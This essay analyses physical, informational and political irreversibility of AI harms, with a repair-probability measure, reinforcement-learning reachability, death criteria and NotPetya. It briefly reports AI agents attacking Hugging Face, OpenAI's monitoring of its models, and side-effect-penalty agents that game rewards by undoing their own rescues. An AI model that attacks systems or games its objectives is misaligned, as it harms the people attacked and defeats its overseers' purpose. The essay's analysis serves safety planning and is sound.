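# Physical, informational and political irreversibility in AI harms

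## What it means for a harm to be irreversible, and three ways it can be

A harm is irreversible when people cannot undo it, either because no means of doing so exists or because nobody will provide what the repair requires. Environmental lawyers and climate scientists have used the idea for decades. More recently, companies and governments have included it in their rules for managing artificial intelligence (AI), because some of the harms that people fear from AI, such as an engineered epidemic, would outlast any effort to repair them. These harms last for different reasons, as three imagined cases show.

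Suppose a small group uses an AI model's advice to make a virus and release it, and ten thousand people die before doctors control the outbreak. A vaccine can prevent further deaths and money can support the families, but undoing the harm would require bringing the dead back to life. That would be impossible even if every government on Earth wanted to help.

Now suppose that nobody releases a virus, but a user gets a model to work out how to make a known virus more dangerous and posts the method online. Undoing this would mean deleting every copy and making sure that nobody who had read the method ever used it or passed it on. That is at least conceivable, and it might even work if only three people had downloaded the file and all three wanted to help. Usually, though, nobody knows who has the file, some of the holders live under governments that won't help, and a single uncooperative reader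 can easily start the copying again.

In the last case, a government hands its policing, surveillance and most of its administration to AI systems that only the head of state controls. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse an order. With AI systems doing that work, the head of state cancels the next election without needing their cooperation. To reverse this, people would have to remove the ruler and rebuild the courts, the parliament and the civil service. This is physically possible, and dictatorships have fallen before, but the officers, judges and voters who would ordinarily remove a ruler have lost their posts, their authority or their votes.

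### In principle and in practice

The deaths in the outbreak are *irreversible in principle* because no known means could restore what the harm took away. The published method and the unremovable government are *practically irreversible* because reversing them is conceivable but would take more time, money or cooperation than one can expect anyone to supply. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein draws much the same contrast for the environment in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). He observes that a lost species is probably lost forever, while climate change threatens to be irreversible "for all practical purposes", since some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

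Because the definition includes the word "known", what counts as irreversible in principle can change as medicine and engineering improve. Until the twentieth century, a stopped heart almost always meant death, but ambulance crews can now restart some of them. Still, nobody planning for an epidemic should count on large changes of this kind.

Practical irreversibility has a looser boundary because it depends on how long one is prepared to wait. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a disturbed state in its glossary, *Annex VII*, as irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. The definition leaves out deliberate repair, which matters a great deal for harms from AI, but its reference to a time scale is still useful for them. A dictatorship that lasts seventy years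 is permanent for nearly every adult who sees it begin, but temporary to a historian writing two centuries later.

Anyone who calls a harm practically irreversible should therefore say over how many years, who could repair it, and why they won't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI failures might permanently ruin civilisation, similarly requires an argument for existential catastrophe to explain how a failure of control would lead to a permanent end state despite the remaining chances of restoration. This requirement seems right, and it is easy to overlook. A society's failure to recover within twenty years does not show that it never will.

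Sunstein (2018) also raises an objection to the whole idea at the outset of *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, which is that every loss is irreversible because time runs in one direction. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he can't get the working afternoon back. In that sense, the concept doesn't distinguish any loss from another. It becomes useful when we specify what is to be restored. After a payment network fails for a day, the network can be restored even though the day is lost, and the network is what people wanted. Specifying this will not settle every dispute, because a partial repair can satisfy one person and not another. Sunstein allows for this by counting a loss as irreparable when something can be done to restore the earlier state of affairs but is not enough, and adds that outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is enough.

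### Physical, informational and political

The three kinds of irreversibility differ in what makes the harm last. In *physical irreversibility*, the harm lasts because it destroyed a living being, a species or a physical structure. In *informational irreversibility*, it lasts because people have copied knowledge or data and nobody can withdraw it from everyone who holds it. In *political irreversibility*, it lasts because the people or institutions that could have undone it have lost the power, the will or the means.

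This classification by cause is separate from the distinction between harms that are irreversible in principle and those that are irreversible only in practice, although the two are somewhat correlated. Most physical losses of life are irreversible in principle. Informational and political harms are usually irreversible only in practice, and it is hard to think of a purely informational or purely political harm that no amount of cooperation could undo.

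| | Irreversible in principle | Practically irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Deaths; the extinction of humanity | Poisoned land that would cost more to clean than anyone will pay |
| Informational | Few if any clear cases | A weapon-relevant method that thousands of strangers have copied |
| Political | Few if any clear cases | A government that no surviving institution can remove |

Physical harm can be reversible. If builders replace a wrecked power station within a couple of years, the damage to the station does not belong in the table, though any deaths caused by the blackout do.

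One kind of irreversible harm can also lead to another. The published method in the second case has killed nobody yet, but strangers keep the ability to kill people with it later, so this sort of informational harm is a lasting source of possible physical harm. An entrenched government can also go on causing deaths, but it does lasting damage even without them, because a population can stay alive and well fed and still lose its say over its future. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats survival as insufficient. To avoid a permanent catastrophe, humanity must also keep, or be able to regain, enough of its civilisation and a meaningful say over its own future.

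### What irreversibility is not

Irreversibility is different from severity, which is the size of a harm, though people often confuse the two. Jones's lost afternoon is permanent but trivial. A cyberattack that closed a country's banks for a week could cost billions, but the banks could work much as before once engineers had restored their backups. International agreements tend to separate the two properties. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, for example, calls for precautions against "serious or irreversible damage", so damage can qualify on either ground. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes a principle for each. Regulators should pay to keep open the option of later preventing irreversible harms whose size and likelihood are unclear, and they should take special precautions against the worst case when a harm could be catastrophic. Human extinction would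 fall under both principles, which may be why discussions of AI so often treat the two properties as one.

How quickly a harm takes effect does not indicate whether it can be repaired. The attack on the banks takes effect within minutes and engineers repair the damage within days, whereas greenhouse gases build up over decades and then stay. A fast harm is dangerous because nobody has time to interrupt it, which is a good reason to prepare in advance.

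Compensation causes more confusion than either, because it often looks like repair. *Reversal* restores what someone lost, while *compensation* gives them something else of value in its place. *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage* (Page and Heyward, 2017) reports that the United Nations climate convention uses "loss" for impacts where restoration is impossible and "damage" for impacts where it is possible. To address what victims should receive, the paper uses the philosopher Robert Goodin's distinction between two forms of compensation. *Means-replacing* compensation gives the victim another way of pursuing the same ends, as when a fund pays a farmer to replace livestock killed by a storm. *Ends-displacing* compensation helps the victim pursue different ends and be as well off overall, as when a state pays for islanders to start again elsewhere because the sea is rising.

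For the farmer, replacement comes very close to reversal. The original animals are dead, but if what mattered was the farm's ability to produce food, that ability has returned. Replacement is further from reversal for the islanders, and for the Inuit caribou hunters whom Page and Heyward discuss. Food from a shop can replace the meat but not the hunt, which is part of the hunters' culture as well as a means of eating. Unless someone can restore the conditions for hunting, they can receive only ends-displacing compensation. Even that may not be enough for some losses. Page and Heyward find no straightforward way to compensate fully for the loss of an ancestral burial site, and suggest apologies and memorials as a supplement. *The Irreplaceability of Place*, an article about residents of small island states who lose their homeland, argues more pessimistically that both of Goodin's forms of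 compensation fail for an irreplaceable good, and that offering people new ends can sometimes add to the harm.

A payment after a fatal outbreak is compensation. Courts and insurers put sums of money on deaths every day, even though death is irreversible. Sunstein argues that people do name prices for irreversible losses, or at least for the risk of them, in reply to critics who find such prices hard to imagine. We therefore cannot conclude that a loss is reversible just because it has a price.

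According to Page and Heyward, whether a disruption is temporary or permanent helps to decide which disruptions to avoid first, but not what kind of help the victims should get.

### Why the question arises in AI testing

Companies that build the most advanced AI models regularly have to choose which harms to avoid first. Before they release a model, they run *capability evaluations*, which test what the model can do. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI concluded from such tests that its model Astra, if suitably equipped, could find unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, all without a human directing the individual steps. That result triggered stronger safeguards. Researchers separately test a model's tendencies, including how often it would use an ability harmfully if left to itself.

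The rule that linked Astra's test results to stronger safeguards comes from a *frontier safety framework*, a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one.

No developer can test for everything with equal care. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a growing set of automated evaluations, which can keep pace with frequent releases, and "deep dives" in which experts check that the automated tests measure the right things. The automated tests are easy to repeat, but the deep dives take specialists' time, and only a limited number of people can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work in a laboratory.

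Safety work also competes for computers and engineers. After OpenAI's own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened security around its research and kept many projects on hold until staff could move them to safer systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI reports in the same post that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Monitoring differs from evaluation, but both use resources the company is willing to spend on safety. Government institutes that test models also have limited staff and computing power.

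So somebody has to set *testing priorities*, which are decisions to evaluate one capability earlier, more often or more thoroughly than another. For example, OpenAI says in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it will prioritise biological evaluations over chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe. The framework also sets broader priorities among whole areas of risk. OpenAI measures biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities in every release that the framework covers. It keeps others, including nuclear and radiological capabilities, in a research category while it works out what the threats are and how to test for them.

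OpenAI closely tracks a risk area only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (people could not already bring it about with existing tools) and "instantaneous or irremediable". *Irremediable* here means that no feasible measures could repair the harm. Like Sunstein, OpenAI lists severity separately from permanence. But the last criterion requires only that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, so a harm that people feel at once could meet it even if they could repair the harm within a month.

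Other ways of setting priorities put less emphasis on permanence. Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who were each asked to pick, from 24 risks, up to three that most concerned them over the next five years. A five-year horizon is better suited to identifying which harms may happen soon than to judging how long they would last.

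The argument for giving permanence some weight of its own is that testing matters more when a harm can't be repaired. When a developer can withdraw a faulty product and restore what it broke, early users' complaints can reveal problems that testing missed, and the damage is temporary. If repair is impossible, the test before release may be the last chance to find the problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, notes that after an existential catastrophe nobody would be in a position to learn from the mistake and build better safeguards, and that some researchers therefore argue for work on preventing such events even at low probability. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026), which ranks eleven types of harm by irreversibility, gives a broader reason that also applies to harms much less severe than extinction, which is that irreversible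 harms limit future options, while people can correct reversible ones. Permanence isn't decisive, though, since a likely harm that takes ten years to repair may deserve testing before a permanent one that almost certainly won't happen.

A developer who agrees to put irreversible harms first still has to decide which kinds of irreversibility count, because each kind calls for different tests. If only losses that are irreversible in principle count, tests for help with lethal biological weapons are a high priority. If knowledge that nobody can withdraw also counts, then what a model reveals matters even when no one has acted on it, and so does releasing the model for anyone to download and copy. If political irreversibility counts, so do surveillance, mass persuasion and control of the most capable systems. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, through rules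 on how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A developer who feared entrenched power more than epidemics might well have included persuasion in the framework.

Anyone dividing up a limited testing effort therefore needs to know which kind of irreversibility should count, and why they would prioritize different risks depending on the kind they choose.

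## How to measure whether a harm can be undone

The objection that every loss is irreversible because time runs in one direction applies to much more than Jones's afternoon of tennis. If a government builds a highway in May, nothing else can happen on that land in May, even if a later government digs up the road. Sunstein, who gives this example, concludes that whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it. An act described narrowly enough, as exactly what happened at a particular time, is irreversible by definition.

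Physics gives the objection some support. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues explain in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (2025) that in thermodynamics, the study of heat and energy, irreversibility is the natural condition of anything on an everyday scale. Complete reversibility is an idea from Newton's mechanics and never quite occurs in the real world. But the word "irreversibility" also has medical and economic senses, which the philosopher Neil Manson distinguishes from the thermodynamic one in *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007). He asks whether each sense only describes a change or also evaluates it.

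The objection applies only to the thermodynamic sense of irreversibility. A surgeon who calls nerve damage irreversible means that no treatment will let the patient use the hand again, and the fact that nobody can relive the past doesn't affect her claim. Economists call an investment irreversible when the investor cannot get the money back, and in this sense an investment can be partly irreversible. If a firm pays $30,000 for a van that it could resell a week later for $20,000, a third of the spending is irreversible. Sunstein lists vehicles and office computers among the purchases that a firm cannot fully reverse, and bonds among those that it can.

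The surgeon and the firm have both specified what they want back. But people can want different things back from the same loss, so whether it can be undone also depends on who is asking. Suppose engineers destroy a wild river and later build an artificial watercourse in its place. A town that only wanted drinking water has recovered what it lost, but someone who valued the river for its origins and history has not. Sunstein draws on environmental ethics for the view that, for that person, no artificial channel could adequately replace the river.

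In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, the economist Aviel Verbruggen (2013) defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore "the functional performance of a system". Reversibility comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. The degree depends on how long the impacts last, how much it costs to revoke them, and how well a substitute could replace what was lost. That last factor depends on how much people value getting the identical thing back rather than something that works as well.

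Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that the concept also matters in public health and medicine. He says it can refer either to the value of keeping options open while information is missing or to the loss of something qualitatively distinctive. If a lost good was unique, few or no substitutes will count as restoring it, but how much it was worth is a separate question.

### A deadline and a budget

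A single quantity can combine these considerations. Let q(T, B) be the probability that the best repair plan anyone knows how to carry out would achieve an acceptable equivalent of the earlier state within time T and budget B. T and B represent Verbruggen's duration and revoking costs, and his concept of substitutability determines which later states count as acceptable equivalents.

A wrecked power station can serve as an example, with invented numbers. For a one-month deadline, q is close to zero whatever the budget, because no factory can deliver a large turbine that quickly. For a three-year deadline, q might be 0.95 with full funding but only 0.05 with a tenth of that. For the people who died in the blackout, q is zero for any deadline and budget.

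A harm is *irreversible in principle* when q = 0 for every T and B. A harm is *practically irreversible* when q is low for any T and B that someone would commit, even though a longer effort or a larger budget might raise q. There is no general rule for how low q has to be, so a planner who uses the second term should give at least a rough figure.

The budget B should include money and everything else a repair needs from other people, including their labour and their willingness to cooperate. Money isn't enough when, for example, someone has read a secret and nobody can find them to pay them to keep quiet. B also depends on who has to make the repair. A rich country can rebuild a flooded town in two years, but the same flood might permanently destroy a village that nobody else will help.

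Researchers are often vague about how soon a harm must be undone to count as reversible. Buhr and colleagues reviewed 91 environmental articles, published between 1997 and 2023, that relied substantially on the idea of irreversibility or reversibility, and found that 74.7 per cent gave no explicit definition. Just over half placed the change on a scale of decades, centuries or millennia. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguished a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A loss that takes 300 years to repair is irreversible on the political horizon but reversible on the ethical one.

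Comparing recovery time with the wrong period can misclassify a harm. An earlier edition of the IPCC's glossary, which Buhr and colleagues quote beside the current one, compared the time natural recovery would take with the time the system had taken to reach the disturbed state. If we applied that test to deliberate repair, the cyberattack on the banks would count as irreversible, because the attack took minutes and the repair took days. A decline that took a century and needed another century to repair would count as reversible. The current definition avoids this problem but requires the user to choose a time scale.

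Because q is the probability under the best known plan, one plan with a good record sets a lower bound on it, but ten failed plans don't set an upper bound, since an eleventh might work. Even for physical systems, inspection is often not enough. Buhr and colleagues quote a 2021 paper by Rosier and colleagues, which found that one generally cannot tell whether an unfamiliar system has passed a tipping point without removing the pressure on it and seeing whether it recovers. Nobody can run that trial in advance on an epidemic or a coup, so estimates of q for AI harms will have to rest on comparison with past harms and on arguments about who would carry out the repair.

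### Reachability in reinforcement learning

Computer scientists calculate something close to q for small artificial worlds. In reinforcement learning, a program, or *agent*, learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Researchers describe its world as a set of *states* (such as the possible positions of every object), the actions the agent can take, and the probability that each action leads to each new state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. One state is *reachable* from another if some policy leads there.

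Many methods for exploring an environment assume that every state can be reached from every other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) informally describes this as a world in which any mistake can eventually be forgiven. The assumption fails for a robot helicopter that is learning to fly, because it cannot recover from a crash by itself. The paper therefore restricts the agent to policies that are *δ-safe*. A policy is δ-safe if, when an operator recalls the agent at a random moment, some return policy would bring it back to its starting state with probability at least δ, a level that the user chooses. With δ = 0.95, the helicopter has at least a 95 per cent chance of landing safely when its operator ends the flight.

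Moldovan and Abbeel also show why an agent must know the way back. In their example, a route back from a state exists in both of two equally likely worlds, but the routes differ and the agent doesn't know which world it is in. They count moving to that state as unsafe. For the same reason, q includes only repair plans that people know about. It excludes a cure that is chemically possible but undiscovered, because such a cure can't help a patient.

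Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is *NP-hard*, so no known procedure can do it quickly for every large world. Moldovan and Abbeel instead impose a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, which keeps the agent safe but may make it explore less than it could. They report safe exploration on grids of up to 50 by 100 squares. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation and tests them on a rover exploring an unknown map, but it assumes a finite world in which each action has one fixed result. Moldovan and Abbeel's approach also needs a probability for each way the world might respond to the agent, which an engineer can reasonably estimate for a helicopter but nobody can for a society after a coup.

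Another drawback of asking only whether the agent can get home is that it treats all failures to return alike. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted an agent that would do its task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They measured reachability as the highest expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the return takes and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. When γ = 1, this is the probability of ever returning under the best policy, or q with no deadline and no limit on the budget. When γ = 0.9, a guaranteed return in ten steps scores only about 0.35, so slow recoveries count for less.

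An obvious penalty for side effects, 1 minus the reachability of the state one wants to preserve, gives every irreversible act the full penalty. An agent that has broken one vase therefore has no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a small puzzle where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it will stay for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. Neither push is strictly reversible, because an agent that pushes the box back from the right ends up on the other side of it. Both pushes therefore get the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter route and leaves the box stuck in the corner.

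Their remedy, *relative reachability*, looks at every state the world could be in. For each state z, it compares how reachable z would have been from a baseline with how reachable z is now, and then averages the losses over all n states:

penalty = (1/n) × the sum over z of max(R(baseline; z) − R(current; z), 0)

Here R(x; z) is the reachability of z from x, and the max ensures that only decreases in reachability count. A box in the corner makes every arrangement with the box elsewhere unreachable, so the agent receives a larger penalty for it than for a box on the right.

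The baseline matters as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues describe a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to snatch the dish away. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted removes that incentive but gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The version that avoided both faults compares each step with what would have happened had the agent done nothing at that step, and follows the consequences forward.

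This suggests a correction to q. The world changes during a repair, so "the earlier state" is sometimes the wrong target, and an acceptable equivalent should mean roughly what would have existed by then without the harm. If an attack destroys a hospital's records system and the repair takes ten years, patients will want roughly the system they would have had by then, not ten-year-old software.

Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent using relative reachability with the step-by-step baseline avoided all three kinds of bad behaviour they tested for. They call the environments simplistic and the result a proof of concept. Their agent kept a separate table entry for every state, which is feasible on a small grid, but ten objects that can each be in ten places already give ten billion states. Relative reachability also averages over all states, so it gives arrangements that people treasure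 the same weight as arrangements that nobody would notice. They also compare it with a measure called *attainable utility*, which replaces the list of states with a set of goals and measures how far each goal is still achievable. That comes closer to what people care about, but somebody has to choose the goals.

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) avoids the long list of states by learning from experience. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes the method as training a classifier to predict whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the change back. Recorded experience contains many vases that go from intact to broken and none that go from broken to intact, so the classifier can learn, without anyone labelling examples, that breakage is hard to reverse. *When to Ask for Help* also trains a reversibility classifier, which its agent uses to check whether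 its current state appears irreversible.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises two features of this approach. The classifier learns from events within a fixed window of time, so it can miss a recovery that takes longer. The agent also allows or blocks actions according to a single threshold for the whole environment, which someone has to retune for each new environment. The method proposed in *Learning to Undo* instead keeps a running estimate of reversibility and adds an operation for rolling back bad steps. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) proposes a reversibility scale for agents that must learn without anyone resetting their environment.

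A classifier can learn about vases from experience because vases break often, but it has no examples of some large real-world harms, such as an engineered epidemic that ends civilisation. It might also class a change as irreversible only because nobody in the records had tried to reverse it.

### Adding up the loss

The example of the hundred vases also shows a weakness in q. One death and a million deaths both give q = 0, so q does not measure how much harm remains. Measuring that requires the *lasting share*, the fraction of a harm left after all feasible repair.

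Suppose a harm at first causes a loss of d₀ per year. A share p of that loss never goes away, and the rest fades at a rate r. After t years, the loss per year is

d(t) = d₀[p + (1 − p)e^(−rt)]

The term e^(−rt) starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero, which leaves a permanent loss of d₀p each year. Adding up the losses over H years gives

total = d₀[pH + (1 − p)(1 − e^(−rH))/r]

In a hypothetical case with d₀ = 100 and r = 0.5, the recoverable part of the loss halves about every 1.4 years. If everything recovers (p = 0), the total loss approaches 100/0.5 = 200. If a fifth of the loss is permanent (p = 0.2), then over 50 years the recoverable part adds 160 and the permanent part adds 20 a year, or 1,000, for a total of about 1,160.

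| Years counted | Total loss if everything recovers | Total loss if a fifth never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 83 |
| 10 | 199 | 359 |
| 50 | 200 | 1,160 |

The two harms do almost the same damage in the first year, so someone who ranked them by that year alone would treat them as equals. Over 50 years, however, one does nearly six times as much damage as the other. A fully recoverable harm would have to start at 580 a year to match the more damaging one over that period.

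In this illustration, reducing the lasting share of the harm would help more than speeding up recovery. Halving the lasting share cuts the 50-year total from 1,160 to 680, while doubling the speed of recovery cuts it only to 1,080. Economists often discount future losses, which narrows the gap between the harm with a permanent part and the one without, but doesn't close it. At 3 per cent a year, the 50-year totals are about 670 and 190.

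These totals require a common unit for everything lost, but people dispute whether a river and a sum of money can be measured on one scale. The formula also assumes that the yearly loss never rises. That assumption fits a damaged power grid better than a published weapon method, which may cause no harm for fifteen years and then kill thousands of people in a week. For such a harm, a planner would have to replace the smooth curve with an *expected loss* for each year, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, and allow it to grow as more people acquire the method.

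## Physical irreversibility: deaths, extinction and damage that can be rebuilt

Physical damage becomes irreversible when no copy of the destroyed structure survives and no surviving process can build it again. A forest can grow back after a fire if its seeds survive in the soil, and a library can replace a burnt book if another library owns a copy. Extinction ends the only process that produced more members of the species. A person's memories and character depend on the fine structure of one brain, which nobody knows how to copy before death or rebuild after it decays.

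That is why q, the chance that the best known repair plan would succeed, is zero for someone who has been dead for a week. The moment when q first reaches zero is less obvious, and doctors and lawyers have argued about it for decades because some organ transplants depend on the answer.

### When a death becomes irreversible

In 1980 American lawyers wrote a model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which most states adopted with few or no changes. Under the Act, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped, but the Act does not define "irreversible". In *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023), the neurologist James Bernat distinguishes two possible meanings of the word. A function has stopped *irreversibly* if available technology cannot restore it, and *permanently*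 if it will not restart by itself and no doctor will try to restart it.

If a dying patient has asked not to be resuscitated, a doctor might still be able to restart her heart when it stops, but nobody will, so the doctor declares her dead on the weaker standard of permanence. Doctors declare some organ donors dead in much the same way, typically five minutes after circulation stops, and then remove the organs. According to Bernat, the loss of circulation is permanent but not yet irreversible when doctors declare death.

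Doctors could prove irreversibility only by attempting resuscitation and failing. They might even have to try ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body and pumps it back. Bernat mentions a few patients whose hearts started again after several days without a beat while ECMO kept their blood moving. If doctors applied this standard strictly, they would have to treat people who had refused treatment.

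Some critics reply that the law still requires irreversibility. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death* (2011), which calls for a moratorium on this kind of donation, cites the presidential commission whose report justified the Act. Wherever the commission wrote "permanent", it then described physical damage that ruled out recovery, and it did not mention a decision against resuscitation. Bernat supports the other reading by citing Alexander Capron, the commission's executive director, who told him that the staff had used "permanent" and "irreversible" interchangeably and had meant "permanent". The commission's text seems the better guide to what the states thought they were adopting, since Capron was recalling his intentions decades later.

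The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, tried to revise the Act. A June 2023 draft of its *Determination of Death Act* included one version with "irreversible" and another with "permanent". According to Scientific American, the commission paused the work indefinitely that autumn because it feared that views about death were too diverse for many states to adopt a revision.

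Technology keeps changing which losses are irreversible in principle. Advisory Board (2022) describes an experimental system at Yale University that restored some functions in the hearts, lungs and brains of pigs an hour after death.

Bernat's "permanent" loss is closer to practical irreversibility, because reversal is possible but nobody will attempt it. *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* (Delmonico, 2010) adds that in organ donors a permanent loss of function quickly and inevitably becomes irreversible. The same could happen in an epidemic if every ECMO machine in a city were in use. A patient whom doctors could have revived elsewhere would be beyond help within minutes. The number of irreversible deaths therefore depends partly on how many machines and nurses the city has. The uncertainty about the moment of death matters little for planning AI tests, though, because it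 covers only minutes or hours.

### One death, many deaths and extinction

A single death destroys a person but leaves almost everything around that person in place. If an epidemic kills most of a country's electrical engineers, the country also loses skills that its power grid needs, and the survivors have to train new engineers before they can repair the grid. Extinction leaves nobody to train, and it makes every other unrepaired harm to humanity irreversible because the budget B in q includes human labour, which would no longer exist.

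The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known argument that this last step matters enormously. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

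Parfit's view depends on the people who could live after the war. With a world population of eight billion, the less deadly war kills 7.92 billion people and leaves 80 million, so killing everyone raises the death toll by only about 1 per cent. But the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and the 80 million could have descendants for much of that time. Some philosophers reject this reasoning because they believe that never being born harms nobody. They see a much smaller difference between the two wars, though they can still regret that the survivors' science, languages and families would end.

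Later definitions focus on the loss of the future. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include outcomes in which people survive, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny.

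The word "premature" in Bostrom's definition is important. Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually in any case, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. Extinction at the latest date physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision.

Under these definitions, genocide falls into a lesser category than existential risk because it kills one group and not humanity as a whole. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes Bostrom for this. Bostrom could answer that a lesser category can still contain terrible things. But a company that tested only for existential risks would have no reason to test whether its model could help someone kill a hundred million people, as long as the rest of humanity would recover.

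### Whether survivors would recover

If the 80 million survivors in Parfit's comparison all die within a generation, both wars end in extinction. Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, examines imagined catastrophes of increasing severity. In the mildest, half of humanity dies but infrastructure and the climate are largely unharmed. She considers extinction within about a generation exceedingly unlikely in this case, because survivors could live on stored food for a year or more while they learned to farm, hunt and gather. In the most severe, 99.99 per cent of people die, leaving about 800,000 survivors, infrastructure is in ruins and the climate changes temporarily. She still considers extinction fairly unlikely.

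These are one researcher's judgements, and there is no past recovery from a global collapse to check them against. Rodriguez calls the work a first step, not a decisive one. It leaves out the possibility that civilisation survives but never regains advanced technology, which she considers in a separate post whose title is now labelled "outdated research". Few other people have studied recovery. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that later employed Rodriguez, suggests this may be because the subject spans history, economics, biology and many other fields.

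"Recovery" is also ambiguous, since it might mean a return to farming, industry or present-day technology. A society that reached any of these stages could collapse again. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* therefore replaces a single recovery with a series of stages, from preindustrial life to settlement of other planets, and allows for repeated collapses. If each recovery had a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of recovering from five collapses in a row would be about 59 per cent.

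The evidence on recovery is thin, but *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* observes that views about it seem to influence where large and growing amounts of money and talent go. These views would also affect how developers test AI models. If recovery is nearly certain, a virus that could kill everyone is far worse than one that could kill most people, and developers should look especially hard for the ability to create the deadlier one. If recovery is doubtful, the two are almost equally bad, so distinguishing between them in testing matters less.

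### Why permanence cannot rank fatal harms

q is zero whether one person dies or a million do, so a rule that puts irreversible harms first would give the same priority to a self-driving car that kills one pedestrian and an engineered virus that kills ten million people. This is the *discrimination problem*: irreversibility can in principle separate deaths from repairable damage, but it cannot rank one fatal harm above another.

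A planner also has to consider the scale of each harm. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a fault in driving software would kill 500 people a year, and that a model has a one in a thousand chance each year of helping to cause an epidemic that kills ten million. The expected deaths from the epidemic are 10,000 a year, twenty times as many as from the fault. The difference comes entirely from the size and likelihood of the harms. Arguments for giving biological capability tests a high priority rely on much the same comparison.

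A count of deaths rates extinction as only about 1 per cent worse than the death of 99 per cent of humanity. A planner who shares Parfit's view that extinction would be far worse must therefore also estimate whether anyone would be left to recover, while someone who rejects that view could rely mainly on the count.

### Damage that can be rebuilt

People can usually rebuild destroyed buildings and machines because the designs, factories and skilled workers survive. How fully and quickly they can do this depends on what else the attack destroyed. A well-documented example is NotPetya, malware that began spreading through infected Ukrainian tax software in June 2017 and that the White House attributed to the Russian military in 2018. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but it seems to have been meant simply to cause havoc, according to the Los Angeles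 Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017).

The Danish shipping company Maersk was one of about 7,000 companies that the malware hit. Its technology chief, Adam Banks, described the recovery in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025). Of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office, eight still worked. Microsoft broke the encryption, but engineers would have had to unlock every device separately, so the fix was useless in practice. Maersk decided to rebuild its Windows systems from scratch.

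To recover from the attack, Maersk needed its Active Directory, the central record of which users and machines may log in. The attack had disabled every copy except one, on a server in Lagos that a power cut had taken offline. A local administrator removed the drive, and Maersk sent its corporate jet to collect them both. Banks estimates that the surviving copy saved as much as four weeks.

How long the recovery took depends on what counts as recovered. The table adds details from Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Maersk’s Adam Banks Reflects on NotPetya Response and Recovery* (2019).

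| What Maersk had to restore | Time taken | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo movement at affected terminals | Up to two days | Los Angeles Times |
| Basic running of its computer systems | Nine days | Riviera |
| All global applications | Two weeks | Infosecurity Magazine (2019) |
| All laptops | Four weeks | Infosecurity Magazine (2019) |
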